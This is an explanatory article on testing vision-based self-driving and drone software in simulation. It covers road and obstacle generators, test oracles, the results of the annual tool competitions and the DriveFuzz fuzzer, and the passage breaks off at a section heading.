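# Testing vision-based self-driving systems in simulation: how scenarios are generated, how failure is decided, and what should count as one

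## What a simulated driving test consists of

Simulation-based testing checks self-driving software before or alongside trials on real roads. The software drives a virtual car through a virtual world, and a program then examines the record of the drive for mistakes. Testers use simulation mainly because road trials are expensive and dangerous. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a self-driving system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. The situations that matter most are also rare in ordinary driving, but in a simulator testers can make a pedestrian step out in front of the car as often as they like.

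The driving software is the *system under test*, and the virtual car it controls is the *ego vehicle*. A *scenario* is what the ego vehicle encounters over a period of time: the road, signs and lights, any roadworks, other road users and their actions, and the weather. People can write scenarios by hand, but much of the research concerns *test generators*, programs that produce them automatically, usually to make the system fail. A description may give a range, such as "the car travels at between 10 and 20 metres per second", and the generator picks an exact value within it. After the run, a rule or procedure called a *test oracle* decides whether the system passed or failed.

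Whether a test is fair also depends on the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, for which the developers built it. Developers learn very little when a lane-keeping system built for motorways slides off a snow-covered mountain track.

### One run, step by step

In a common test in the research literature, the car must keep to the right-hand lane of an empty two-lane road across flat grass. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses this set-up in BeamNG.tech, a commercial driving simulator. The generator supplies only a list of points on a map. The test software draws a smooth curve through them, with the start at the first point and the goal at the last, as Biagiola and Klikovits (2024) explain in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, their report on an annual contest between road generators. The road is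 a *valid test* if it stays on the map, does not cross itself and does not bend too sharply.

Suppose the system under test is DAVE-2, a neural network built at NVIDIA that turns camera images directly into steering commands (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*). The simulator renders the view from a virtual camera at the front of the car and passes the image to the network, which returns a steering command. Many systems also return a speed or throttle command, but DAVE-2 controls only steering, so speed has to be set separately. The simulator's physics engine calculates where the command takes the car over the next fraction of a second. The simulator then moves the car there, renders a new image, and repeats the cycle.

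This is a *closed loop* because the system's commands move the vehicle, which changes what its camera captures next. Each steering error therefore slightly alters every image that follows. At 30 frames per second, the rate at which DAVE-2 ran, a car doing 25 km/h moves about 23 centimetres between frames.

While the car drives, the simulator keeps a log. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) contains the logs of 32,580 such runs, with the car's x, y and z coordinates at each time step alongside readings such as wheel speed and brake temperature. The oracle uses the log to decide whether the run failed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes an oracle that computes the car's greatest distance from the centre line and fails the run if that distance exceeds a threshold. Other road tests measure the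 share of the car's body outside the lane. The oracle does not use the camera images, and it does not have to estimate the car's position because the simulator sets it.

Simulating a single road in BeamNG.tech takes 30 to 40 seconds, and more elaborate scenarios take minutes. In the 2024 contest, each generator tested between 200 and 370 roads in a three-hour session. Because this is only a small fraction of the possible roads, researchers put a lot of effort into choosing which ones to test.

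A closed-loop test can also be built from recorded video instead of a virtual world. Bojarski and colleagues used video recorded in a car with a human driver. Their simulator fed the network's steering command into a model of the vehicle's motion, then shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to approximate the view from the car's new position. If the car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. The score deducted six seconds of autonomous driving for each intervention, so 10 interventions in 600 seconds gave 1 − (10 × 6)/600, or 90% autonomy. The method works only close to the recorded path. It treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and buildings, and the distortion grows with the size of the shift. Zhong and colleagues excluded simulations built on recorded data from their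 survey, objecting among other things that such simulations quickly become unrealistic once the car deviates.

Three fully synthetic simulators recur in the literature:

- Udacity's simulator is an open-source program common in lane-keeping studies, though Birchler and colleagues list it among those whose development has stopped or slowed.
- BeamNG.tech, which shares its base with a commercial driving game, models how the car's body and parts deform under load, and academics can use it free of charge.
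- CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, with ready-made towns, traffic and weather.

They are not interchangeable, since the same system can pass on a road in one and fail on it in another.

### The oracle problem

In most software testing, the tester knows the right answer. For example, a sorting routine that receives 3, 1, 2 should return 1, 2, 3. But nobody can write down the right steering angle for every image a car's camera might produce. Software engineers call this lack of a reference answer the oracle problem.

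The closest thing to a set of correct answers is a recording of a human driver, in which each image comes with the steering angle the human chose. Comparing a network's angle with the human's is easy. In a lecture on *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) uses the example of two angles, 0.23 and 0.25, that differ by 0.02. But the human's angle is only one acceptable answer. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) examined moments when a network disagreed with the human and the car still drove safely. On one right-hand bend, the human steered about 10 degrees and the network about 16. Elsewhere, the network began a left turn a few frames before the human did. These differences count as errors when the network is compared with the recording, even though they only reflected a different driving style.

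In a closed-loop test, the network's own commands determine where the car goes, so the camera soon produces images that no human drove through and that have no label, not even an imperfect one. The oracle therefore has to judge where the car went, how fast it drove and what it hit, instead of the commands themselves. The simulator provides these facts exactly and without extra work, but somebody still has to choose how far from the lane centre is too far, or how small a gap to the next car is too small. Two reasonable choices can give opposite verdicts on the same run.

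### Testing the network or testing the car

*Model-level* testing feeds a network stored images and compares its outputs with the labels. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| between each image's label yᵢ and the network's output f(xᵢ). The test fails if the error reaches a chosen threshold. *System-level* testing lets the network drive a real or simulated vehicle. Model-level testing is far quicker and cheaper, so it matters a good deal whether its results agree with those of system-level testing.

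There are reasons to expect that a network's errors on single images won't predict how well it drives. A car at 25 km/h whose heading is off by one degree moves sideways about 12 centimetres every second. That error looks negligible on any single image, but if nothing corrects it, the car is a metre out of place after a little over eight seconds. A network can also make one large error and steer back before it causes a failure.

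Early results suggested that a network's errors on stored images are a poor guide to how well it drives. According to Stocco and colleagues, Codevilla and colleagues found in 2018 that these errors did not correlate with driving quality in the CARLA simulator, and that two networks with similar errors could drive very differently. In 2020 Haq and colleagues ran two networks through 50 random scenarios in a commercial simulator. In many runs the car strayed too far from its lane even though the average steering error stayed under the threshold of 0.1, or 2.5 degrees. They explained that small errors accumulate as the car drives but cannot do so on stored images. Tests of *planners*, which choose a path from maps and tracked road users rather than images, can show a similar mismatch. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that a neural planner beat a simple car-following rule by 0.52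 to 0.30 when the scoring only compared proposed paths with recorded driving, but lost by 0.47 to 0.73 when the planners' choices moved the car.

Stocco and colleagues tried to replicate Haq's study and came to doubt its method. The reference angles came from an autopilot that took its own path through each scenario, so it was never in the position the network was in when things went wrong. Haq's team also averaged the error over the whole run. If a car drives for 57 seconds with an error of 0.05 and then for 3 seconds with an error of 0.5 before leaving the road, the average is about 0.07 and the run passes.

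The replication used a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track, together with a simulated copy of both. The researchers made two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, fail by corrupting the camera images with effects such as fog, blur and noise. They examined only the 63 frames from the three seconds before the car left the track. For each frame, they found the most similar-looking training image from the same part of the track and used its label as the reference.

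With 18 failing and 18 uneventful cases per network, the two kinds of test now agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in simulation. On the physical car the figures were 83% and 86%, although the paper's own table of counts gives 29 of 36 for Chauffeur, which is 81%. Applying Haq's whole-run matching to the simulated runs brought the disagreement back. The table shows 11 missed failures out of 18 for Autumn and 9 for Chauffeur. (The text gives different figures, all 18 and 44%, but the direction is the same.)

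This is good evidence that the errors behind a crash are visible on individual images, if one knows which images to look at, but much weaker evidence that stored images can replace driving. The researchers had to let the car leave the track before they could find the three seconds that preceded the failure. A team with only stored images and no closed-loop run has no such window to examine. All the failures also came from corrupted images on a single circuit, and one would expect such images to cause large errors on individual frames. The uneventful cases for each network came from one clean lap.

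### Which systems under test use cameras

A crash in a simulator is evidence about a system's vision only if the system received images and they influenced what it did. This is easy to forget because studies of quite different software use the same simulators and vocabulary.

DAVE-2, Autumn and Chauffeur are neural networks that turn camera images into steering. DAVE-2 receives only the images from one front camera, and Bojarski and colleagues trained it on human driving without labels for lane markings. In *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022) note that, as a side effect, the position of the sun and the car's own shadow influence how DAVE-2 drives. Turning a road to face another compass direction may therefore make it a different test for DAVE-2, even though the road's shape has not changed.

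*Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes InterFuser, a driving system for CARLA that uses three colour cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A neural network combines the inputs into a planned path and a map of nearby objects, and a hand-written controller then uses the map to limit the car to a speed that should be safe. The cameras matter, particularly for traffic lights, but a collision could equally start with the lidar, the fusion or the controller. Drone tests usually use PX4-Avoidance, open-source obstacle-avoidance software for aircraft that run the PX4 autopilot. It works from depth cameras, whose pixels hold distances, so its failures have little to do with recognising things by colour or texture.

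Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, is harder to classify. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes its design as modular, with separate software for perception, planning and control, and hardware that includes cameras, lidar and radar. A tester can simulate all the sensor data, or bypass perception and give the planner a list of objects with their exact positions. Both count as testing Apollo, and the large table of studies in Zhong and colleagues' survey lists the simulator and the system but not what input the system received.

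The same table lists several studies of "CARLA PID". A PID controller is a standard formula for keeping a vehicle on a path that something else has planned, and it processes no images. One of those studies, AutoFuzz, also tested LBC, a network that does take images, so only its LBC failures could come from misreading them. CARLA's rule-based drivers can also use the simulator's internal data. Shao and colleagues used one that did to collect InterFuser's training examples.

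Even a test of a complete modular system does not establish what caused a collision. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages passed between modules during whole-system tests and used them to rerun the planning module alone. The reruns detected the same 658 collisions as the original tests. Perception could still be at fault, because a rerun would repeat any mistake in the recorded list of objects. To tell whether perception or planning was at fault, a tester has to compare that list with the simulator's record of what was really there.

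Two widely used driving systems receive no images. BeamNG.AI, the driver that comes with BeamNG.tech, plans its whole trajectory before the run from the exact geometry of the road. A setting called the risk factor controls how aggressively it drives. According to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022), high values may lead it to cut corners. Driver.AI also starts from the road's geometry. For each bend it computes a maximum safe speed v = √(μrg), where r is the radius of the turn, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, which the user enters. With μ at 0.8, a 50-metre bend allows about 71 km/h. If the true value is 0.6, the limit is about 62 km/h and the car enters the bend too fast. Because neither program uses images, when one leaves its lane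 the fault may lie in its planning, its settings or its control of the car, but not in its vision.

Research on systems that drive without a camera can still be presented as work on vision. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) names vision-based navigation as the field its contest serves, but the contest reuses the SensoDat logs, which record 81 sensors, none of them a camera. The 2024 contest ran the same test generators against BeamNG.AI, which drives without a camera, and a DAVE-2 network, which uses one. Of the three entrants, OptAngle found the most failures against BeamNG.AI, averaging 167 per session, but it averaged only 3 against DAVE-2. CRAG averaged 41 and 17. The organisers set different speed limits and tolerances for the two drivers, so the camera alone cannot explain the gap.

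## Generating roads and obstacles by search

### From numbers to a road

A search program changes a short list of numbers, and a fixed procedure turns the list into a road. In the annual car-testing contest, the numbers are the coordinates of points on a flat map 200 metres square. The contest software joins the points with cubic splines, which are polynomial pieces that meet without a kink, and lays two lanes of fixed width along the curve. It then checks that the road is valid. It has to check the finished road as well as the points, because the curve can leave the map even when every point lies inside it (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021, *SBST Tool Competition 2021*). A rejected road never reaches the simulator and doesn't count as a failure.

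The contest rules out bends too sharp to drive without entering the opposite lane. Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) knew of no agreed curvature limit in the literature, and in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* they limited curvature to between −0.1 and 0.1 per metre. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so the tightest bend they allowed has a radius of 10 metres.

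A generator can also store the road as a list of curvatures. Each value κ applies to a stretch of length Δs, over which the road turns by κ × Δs radians, to the left if κ is positive and to the right if it is negative. Each stretch starts where the previous one ended, so the generator can easily join the first half of one road to the second half of another. If it joined two lists of coordinates this way, the road would usually jump across the map in the middle. But changing an early curvature swings the rest of the road, which may then leave the map or cross itself.

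Other generators use different curves. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021) builds roads from Bézier curves, which are shaped by control points that mostly lie off the curve. OptAngle, an entrant in the 2024 contest, stores a road as the angles between fixed-length segments.

### One round of a genetic algorithm

Most road generators use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate roads, combines and alters them, and discards the worst. The example below uses made-up roads of six 20-metre stretches.

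| Road | Curvature of each stretch (per metre) |
|---|---|
| Parent A | 0, 0, 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0 |
| Parent B | 0.03, −0.03, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Child after crossover | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Child after mutation | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.08 |

Parent A is straight for 60 metres and then bends gently, with a radius of 50 metres. Parent B starts with an S-bend and ends in a bend with a radius of 20 metres. *Crossover* cuts both lists after the third value and joins the first half of A to the second half of B. The child is straight for 80 metres and then turns through about 115 degrees over the last 40 metres. *Mutation* changes one value at random. Here it changes the last one, which tightens the end of the bend to a radius of 12.5 metres.

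The program then checks the child road, which is valid because its sharpest curvature is below 0.1, it doesn't cross itself and it fits on the map. A mutation to 0.15 would have produced a radius of under 7 metres and made the road invalid. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) describes a generator, Deeper, that tries up to five crossover points to obtain two valid children and moves a different control point if a mutation makes the road invalid.

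The simulator now drives the car along the child road and returns a *fitness*, the number the search tries to maximize. Suppose fitness is the largest share of the car's body that left the lane at any moment, and that it was 5% on parent A, 30% on parent B and 60% on the child. If a run fails only above 85%, the car passed on all three roads. But it came closest to failing on the child, so the child replaces A in the population, and the next round starts from roads that bring the car closer to failure. Pass or fail results alone would not have distinguished the child from A.

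Simulation time limits how many rounds the search can run. A three-hour contest session allows 200 to 370 roads, enough for five to nine rounds with a population of 40. Much of the work on generators therefore tries to make better use of each simulation, or to replace some simulations with a *surrogate model*, a faster program that estimates their outcome.

### What the main generators change

AsFault, an early open-source generator, uses the basic method. As Birchler and colleagues describe it, a genetic algorithm refines roads until the car drives off its lane, and the tool reports how often this happened and on which road segments. SWAT used AsFault's way of assembling a road from segments, but instead of searching, it chose straights and turns at random, with probabilities that depended on the previous segment. In the 2021 contest, more than 95% of its roads were valid, but it found fewer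 than two failures on average in two hours.

*SWAT tool at SBST* describes a plan to add a genetic algorithm with two fitness functions. One would measure how far a car strayed from the road, using a simplified car model in place of the simulator, and the other would measure how much the tests differed. SWAT's successor, AmbieGen, has these two aims, fault-revealing power and diversity, according to *Modelling and Search-Based Testing of Robot Controllers Using Enzymatic Numerical P Systems* (2023). It uses NSGA-II, which keeps the two scores separate and ranks a road highly if no other road beats it on one aim while at least matching it on the other. The search can therefore keep an unusual road that causes only a small deviation, as well as a familiar road that makes the car fail. Deeper also used NSGA-II, but its second aim was to keep roads short. In 2021 it found few failures, and they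 were similar to one another.

Frenetic searches over curvatures and tries to maximise the car's distance from the lane centre. Once it finds a failing road, it applies mutations such as mirroring to produce different-looking roads that will probably fail too. This is an easy way to raise a diversity score, though a mirrored road may well expose the same weakness. In the two-hour sessions of 2021, 26% of Frenetic's roads were invalid, mostly because their turns were too sharp. A revised version, FreneticV, averaged less than one invalid road per session the following year.

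Blattner and colleagues' generator, Frenilla, searches for roads without running the simulator. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 12,561 road segments from earlier simulations to estimate the probability that the car is out of bounds at each point on a road. A road's fitness is the sum of these probabilities. Each road is a list of 50 curvatures, and a mutation inserts a bend by setting seven neighbouring values to the same random number. In each round, the algorithm selects the 3,000 roads with the highest fitness, then keeps the 2,000 of those that differ most from the rest.

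The results look spectacular. In two hours of simulation, about 509 of just under 800 Frenilla roads failed, compared with the 20 to 25 failures that Blattner and colleagues read off a chart of Frenetic's contest results. But the comparison is far from even:

- Frenilla's tests failed when 15% or 30% of the car was outside the lane (the paper gives both figures), whereas the shorter contest sessions required 85%.
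- Frenetic's two hours had to cover generating the roads. Frenilla's covered only simulating them, and left out the earlier simulations that supplied its training data.
- On average, a Frenilla road lay within 0.15 of its nearest training road, by a measure on which the researchers treated anything under 0.2 as a duplicate. Only about 300 of the 1,174 roads were further away than that.

*WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) describes WOGAN, a tool that learns without any earlier data. It spends the first 20% of its simulations on random roads, then trains two neural networks on the results: a generator that imitates the roads with the highest fitness, and an analyser that predicts a road's fitness. The generator proposes many roads, and WOGAN simulates the one with the highest predicted fitness, then retrains both networks on the enlarged data.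 The analyser is a surrogate model, but unlike Frenilla's, it is updated after every simulation.

WOGAN has no built-in definition of a valid road, and about half its proposals were invalid. The developers considered this a minor problem because a program can check validity in advance with almost no computation. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* gives another reason to train a generator instead of collecting failures. Testers can keep drawing new tests from it after training, or retrain it when the system under test changes, which may take less effort than starting again.

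All these methods treat the driving software as a black box. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses the software's internals, which is possible when the system under test is a neural network. It computes which parts of the camera image most influence the network's output, and favours moving the road's control points near those parts. In driving experiments, it exposed up to 27% more failures than a comparable tool with unguided mutations. Few other road generators base their search on how the system processes its camera images.

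### The car-testing contests

The contest began in 2021 with five generators, all tested on the same driving system, BeamNG.AI, which does not use a camera. Sessions lasted either two hours, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, or five hours, with no speed limit. A run failed when more than 85% of the car's area was outside the lane, or 95% in the longer sessions. These thresholds let a lot of bad driving pass. Frenetic and GABExploit, which evolves Bézier curves, found at least ten times as many failures as the others. GABExploit was erratic, finding more than 120 failures in some sessions and none in others.

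The organisers also wanted the failures to differ. For each failure, they compared the surrounding 60 metres of road with the road around every other failure, took the largest difference, and then averaged these values across all failures. This formula is flawed because if 49 failures happen on identical roads and one on a very different road, every failure differs greatly from at least one other, and the set gets the highest possible score.

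Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues (2022), in *SBST Tool Competition 2022*, replaced this measure with a grid. Its two axes were the number of compass directions the road covers and how much the steering angle varied, each divided into ten intervals. A generator's diversity was the share of cells in which it had a failure, out of all the cells that any generator had reached. The final score was

Score = 0.6 × diversity + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.2 × effectiveness,

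where efficiency measures how many roads the tool generates in a given time and effectiveness is the share of its roads that are valid. Each tool had an hour to generate roads and two hours of simulated driving.

The 2022 contest also added DAVE-2 as a second driver. The organisers trained it on images and steering angles recorded while BeamNG.AI drove down the centre of the lane.

Under the new score, AmbieGen won with BeamNG.AI even though it averaged only 90 failures to WOGAN's 330, because its failures covered more of the grid. That seems right if the aim is to learn about different weaknesses. EvoMBT's result with DAVE-2 is harder to defend. Its diversity rounded to zero, but it scored 0.200 because it never produced an invalid road, while AdaFrenetic found slightly more varied failures and scored 0.044.

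In 2023 the organisers dropped efficiency and effectiveness and ranked tools on diversity alone. They also added two axes to the grid, the sharpest bend and the car's average position in the lane (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023, *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*). In 2024 they grouped similar failures into clusters, and half of a tool's diversity score depended on how many clusters it reached and how evenly it covered them.

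| Year | Winner | Winner's failures per session (BeamNG.AI / DAVE-2) | Most failures with BeamNG.AI | Most failures with DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AmbieGen | 90 / 15 | WOGAN, 330 | AmbieGen, 15 |
| 2023 | CRAG | 43 / 6 | CRAG, 43 | CRAG, 6 |
| 2024 | CRAG | 41 / 17 | OptAngle, 167 | CRAG, 17 |

CRAG systematically lists combinations of bend lengths and curvatures, then searches for a specific road within each combination. In 2024, with BeamNG.AI, it scored slightly lower on diversity than AmbieGenVAE, a later version of AmbieGen. It won because it did much better with DAVE-2, where Biagiola and Klikovits counted 17 failures for CRAG and 2 for AmbieGenVAE.

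The two drivers' numbers aren't comparable, because in 2023 and 2024 the organisers limited DAVE-2 to 25 km/h and failed it when 10% of the car left the lane. The slower driving also meant that fewer roads fitted into a session.

The contests show that a generator tuned on one driver can do badly on another. In 2022, WOGAN averaged only 3 failures with DAVE-2, against 15 for AmbieGen and 11 for FreneticV. Peltomäki and colleagues blamed their choice of fitness, which measured how much of the car left the lane. On most random roads DAVE-2 kept almost all of the car inside, so nearly every road had a fitness close to zero and the networks had little to learn from. The researchers concluded that they should have measured the distance from the car's centre to the lane edge, which varies even when the whole car is in the lane.

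### Selecting tests from existing roads

In 2025 the contest switched from generating new roads to *test selection*. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, gave entrants roads from the SensoDat logs and asked them to pick the ones on which the car had failed. Test selection is meant for teams that change their driving software but may not have time to rerun all their old tests.

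An earlier tool, SDC-Scissor, uses features of each road's shape, such as its length and the angles of its turns, to predict whether the car will fail before running any simulation. Birchler and colleagues found that it identified about a third more failing tests than random selection. Its predictions got worse when they trained it on one driving system's runs and applied it to another's, so which features predict failure depends at least partly on the driving system.

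SensoDat has 36 collections of tests. In the 2025 contest, each of five tools could learn from 80% of a collection and then selected tests from the other 20%. On average, 80% of the tests selected by the best tool, ITS4SDC, were failures, compared with 38% for random selection. ITS4SDC needed about 65 seconds of simulation per failure, compared with 156 for random selection.

None of the contest's measures counted the failures a tool missed, so a tool that selected few tests could look almost as good as one that found most of the failures. The averages suggest that each round had about 180 tests, of which perhaps 70 were failures, and that ITS4SDC found around 55 of these by selecting 68 tests. Another entrant, DRVN Tool, was nearly as accurate, at 74%, but it selected only 14 tests and so found about 10 failures. The 2026 contest by Aryan and colleagues was instead on test prioritisation,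 which means ordering tests so that the likely failures run first.

### Which roads make the car fail

In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to find out what failing roads have in common. For 6,122 SensoDat tests, half of them failures, they computed 19 features of the road's shape and 181 features of the car's behaviour. Their method, *instance space analysis*, selects the features most closely related to whether a test passes and uses them to place every test on a two-dimensional map that separates failing and passing tests as far as possible.

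The typical failing road has a long straight followed by a sharp bend, like the child road in the worked example. BeamNG.AI drives as close to the speed limit as it can, so it builds up speed on the straight and reaches the bend too fast. Roads with one bend after another caused fewer failures, presumably because the car never builds up speed. Sharpness alone is a poor predictor of failure. The correlation between a road's largest angle and failure was −0.35, so the sharpest bend on a failing road was, if anything, a little gentler than on a passing one.

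Road length was the strongest single predictor of failure, with a correlation of −0.71, meaning that the car failed more often on shorter roads. Shortness itself seems unlikely to cause failures, since a longer road gives the car more opportunities to leave its lane. All the roads came from Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen, so the correlation may reflect the kinds of road those searches tended to produce.

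Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict a test's outcome. The best one used both road and behaviour features and reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, maximum 1) of 0.936. They present this as a way to predict results without running the test, but the behaviour features include how much the car steered and how often its stability control switched on, which are known only after the car has driven the road. For a new test, the relevant score is 0.889, from road features alone. That is still high, but it applies to BeamNG.AI, and a network that steers from images could have trouble with quite different roads.

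### Placing obstacles in front of a drone

The drone contest, which started in 2024, has the same structure but uses boxes instead of roads. It tests PX4-Avoidance. The drone's mission is to fly through a series of points, and the generator places boxes in an area of 70 by 40 metres. The boxes must not overlap or extend outside this area. The organisers count a flight as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box, so the contest rewards near misses as well as crashes.

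A flight earns 5 points if the smallest clearance is under 0.25 metres, 2 points if it is between 0.25 and 1 metre, and 1 point if it is between 1 and 1.5 metres. Because the same set-up can produce different flights, the organisers simulate each test three times and average the points. The score for a test is

10 × points / (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes).

A four-minute flight past two boxes with a clearance of 0.8 metres scores (10 × 2)/(4 × 4) = 1.25. The same flight past three boxes would score 0.56. The formula rewards generators for producing simple set-ups, where it is easier to understand what went wrong.

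One simulated flight takes several minutes, so surrogates are even more attractive here than for cars. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, describe the generator that won both drone contests in 2025 without using evolutionary search. It places two boxes, which they had found were enough to force the drone into an S-shaped path. The first box blocks the planned path, with one third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other, and is angled to draw the drone towards the shorter side. The second stands close to the first and at right angles to it, so the drone has to squeeze past as it turns back towards its goal. A simplified simulator runs the drone's real path planner but replaces the flight physics with a few rules of thumb, which makes it about ten times faster. Only set-ups that look dangerous there go on to the full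 simulator.

A later paper, *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026), replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network. A network trained on one mission would normally be useless for another, because the boxes and the flight path are in different places. But shifting and rotating the whole scene doesn't change the distances between the path and the boxes, so the researchers trained the network on a single straight flight. For a new mission, they move and turn one segment of the route to match the training flight, then generate pairs of boxes around it. The network predicts the smallest clearance for each pair. The researchers keep the pairs that look dangerous and differ most from one another, move them back to the original position and simulate them.

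With this method, 375 of 900 simulated flights were dangerous, or 42%, compared with about 10% (265 of 2,716) for the random generator that supplied the training data. Including the training simulations lowers the method's rate to 18%, or 640 of 3,616. The advantage grows each time somebody reuses the network on a new mission, which is the purpose of the symmetry trick.

The network's predictions are less accurate on complicated routes. The typical error was 0.71 metres on the mission that crosses the obstacle area once, but 1.35 and 1.46 metres on missions that cross it two and three times. Those larger errors are almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold the network is supposed to apply. The network's input covers only one segment, and the drone may pass the same boxes again on another.

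Shrinah and colleagues also rescored past entrants on the three missions common to every edition. Their new method came first under the 2025 rules, ahead of Shrinah and Eder's earlier winner. Those rules gave three quarters of the weight to dangerous flights and one quarter to diversity. Under the 2026 rules, which gave half the weight to danger and split the rest between the variety of the boxes and the variety of the flight paths, a generator called Intelligent-UAV-Gen came first and the new method second. The new method had the advantage of training simulations that didn't count towards its budget of 100 per mission.

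The 2026 rules also revealed a weakness that the earlier scoring had hidden. The new method produced the most varied boxes on all three missions, but its flights ranked third of four generators for variety on one mission and last on the other two. The researchers suspect that its boxes were too small and too close to the chosen segment to push the drone onto very different paths. TLQD, another entrant, produced far fewer dangerous flights, but they were by far the most varied.

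## Generating the behaviour of other road users

Unlike roads and boxes, cars and pedestrians move, so a traffic generator also has to decide where each of them goes, how fast and when. Most tools do this by *fuzzing*, a technique first used to find crashes in ordinary software. A driving fuzzer starts from a *seed*, usually a scenario that the ego vehicle can complete without trouble. It alters the paths, speeds or timing of the other road users, simulates the resulting variants, keeps those in which the ego vehicle came closest to failing, and repeats the process on them.

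Ordinary fuzzers often measure progress by how much of a program's code has run. That works badly for driving software, which repeats the same loops whatever the traffic does, so a driving fuzzer has to score how the car drives. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) fuzzed the open-source driving system Autoware for six hours. The share of its code that had run soon levelled off at about 32%, but the car kept misbehaving in new ways.

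### DriveFuzz

Kim and colleagues built the fuzzer DriveFuzz for the CARLA simulator. Each of their 40 seeds is a start and a goal on an empty road in sunny weather, and they first confirmed that the system under test could complete each trip. In each cycle, DriveFuzz adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a puddle (an invisible patch of slippery road). It then makes several variants by changing the new element or the weather, and simulates each one.

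DriveFuzz saves a scenario as a failure if the ego vehicle hits something, breaks a traffic rule or stands still for 60 seconds without good reason. If there is no failure, it keeps the variant with the worst driving and adds another element to it in the next cycle. After a set number of cycles without a failure, it moves on to a new seed.

A vehicle or pedestrian added by the fuzzer can obey all the traffic rules, carry out a list of manoeuvres such as lane changes, head straight for its destination regardless of what is in the way, or stay where it is. To keep scenarios physically possible, the fuzzer starts road users a few metres apart and limits vehicles to about 20 mph and pedestrians to about 6 mph.

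DriveFuzz measures bad driving with the score

score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/d).

A, B and T count the simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. Acceleration or braking is hard if it reaches 0.6 g, which would take a car from standstill to 60 mph in under five seconds. O counts frames with oversteer, in which the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more than the driver steers, and U counts frames with understeer, in which the front tyres lose grip and the car turns less. The variable d is the smallest distance to another road user, and c is a weight the tester chooses. The researchers based the score on US accident statistics, in which reckless or clumsy driving accounts for 52% of fatal accidents with a known cause.

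Suppose c is 1 and distance is in metres. In one run, the car brakes hard for 12 frames, turns hard for 3 and passes 2 metres from the nearest vehicle, so it scores −(12 + 3 + 0.5) = −15.5. In another, it drives smoothly but passes 0.25 metres from a pedestrian and scores −4. DriveFuzz would keep the first run, although the car came closer to hitting someone in the second. Because the score counts frames, one long spell of braking can outweigh a near miss unless the tester sets c high. The braking may also have been the right response to a car cutting in.

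This affects which failures the search finds, but it doesn't make any verdict wrong, since separate rules decide whether a run failed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if somebody painted a false curved lane on a straight road, a car could follow it smoothly onto the pavement and keep a good score until it got there. A camera-guided system could easily fail like this, and the score would not guide the search towards such a failure.

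The score does help with other failures. DriveFuzz found an average of 19 misbehaviours per six-hour session on Autoware with the score and 10 without it.

Overall, the researchers traced the failures to 34 bugs. Autoware had 18, one of them already known, and Behavior Agent, a rule-based driver that comes with CARLA, had 13. The other three were in CARLA itself. Some examples:

- At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware's lidar registered the level road ahead as an obstacle, and the car stopped for good.
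- Autoware's perception and planning software both treated the car as a point with no width, so its bumper could hit a stationary vehicle while turning. In one test this happened only if the vehicle stood within a particular 66-centimetre stretch of road.
- Behavior Agent looked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it hit vehicles in the lane it was turning into.
- When its wheels slipped on a puddle, Behavior Agent kept accelerating to reach its target speed, then shot forward and lost control on the dry road beyond.

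Few of the 30 new bugs in the two driving systems concern vision, and 21 were in planning or control. Three bugs arose because Autoware detected traffic lights, stop signs and speed signs but failed to label them. Another caused it to miss small objects when it combined lidar and camera data. Four more arose because neither system tried to evade a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind. Kim and colleagues treat this as a missing feature, but that does not settle whether the ego vehicle could have avoided those collisions.

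### What other fuzzers alter and optimise

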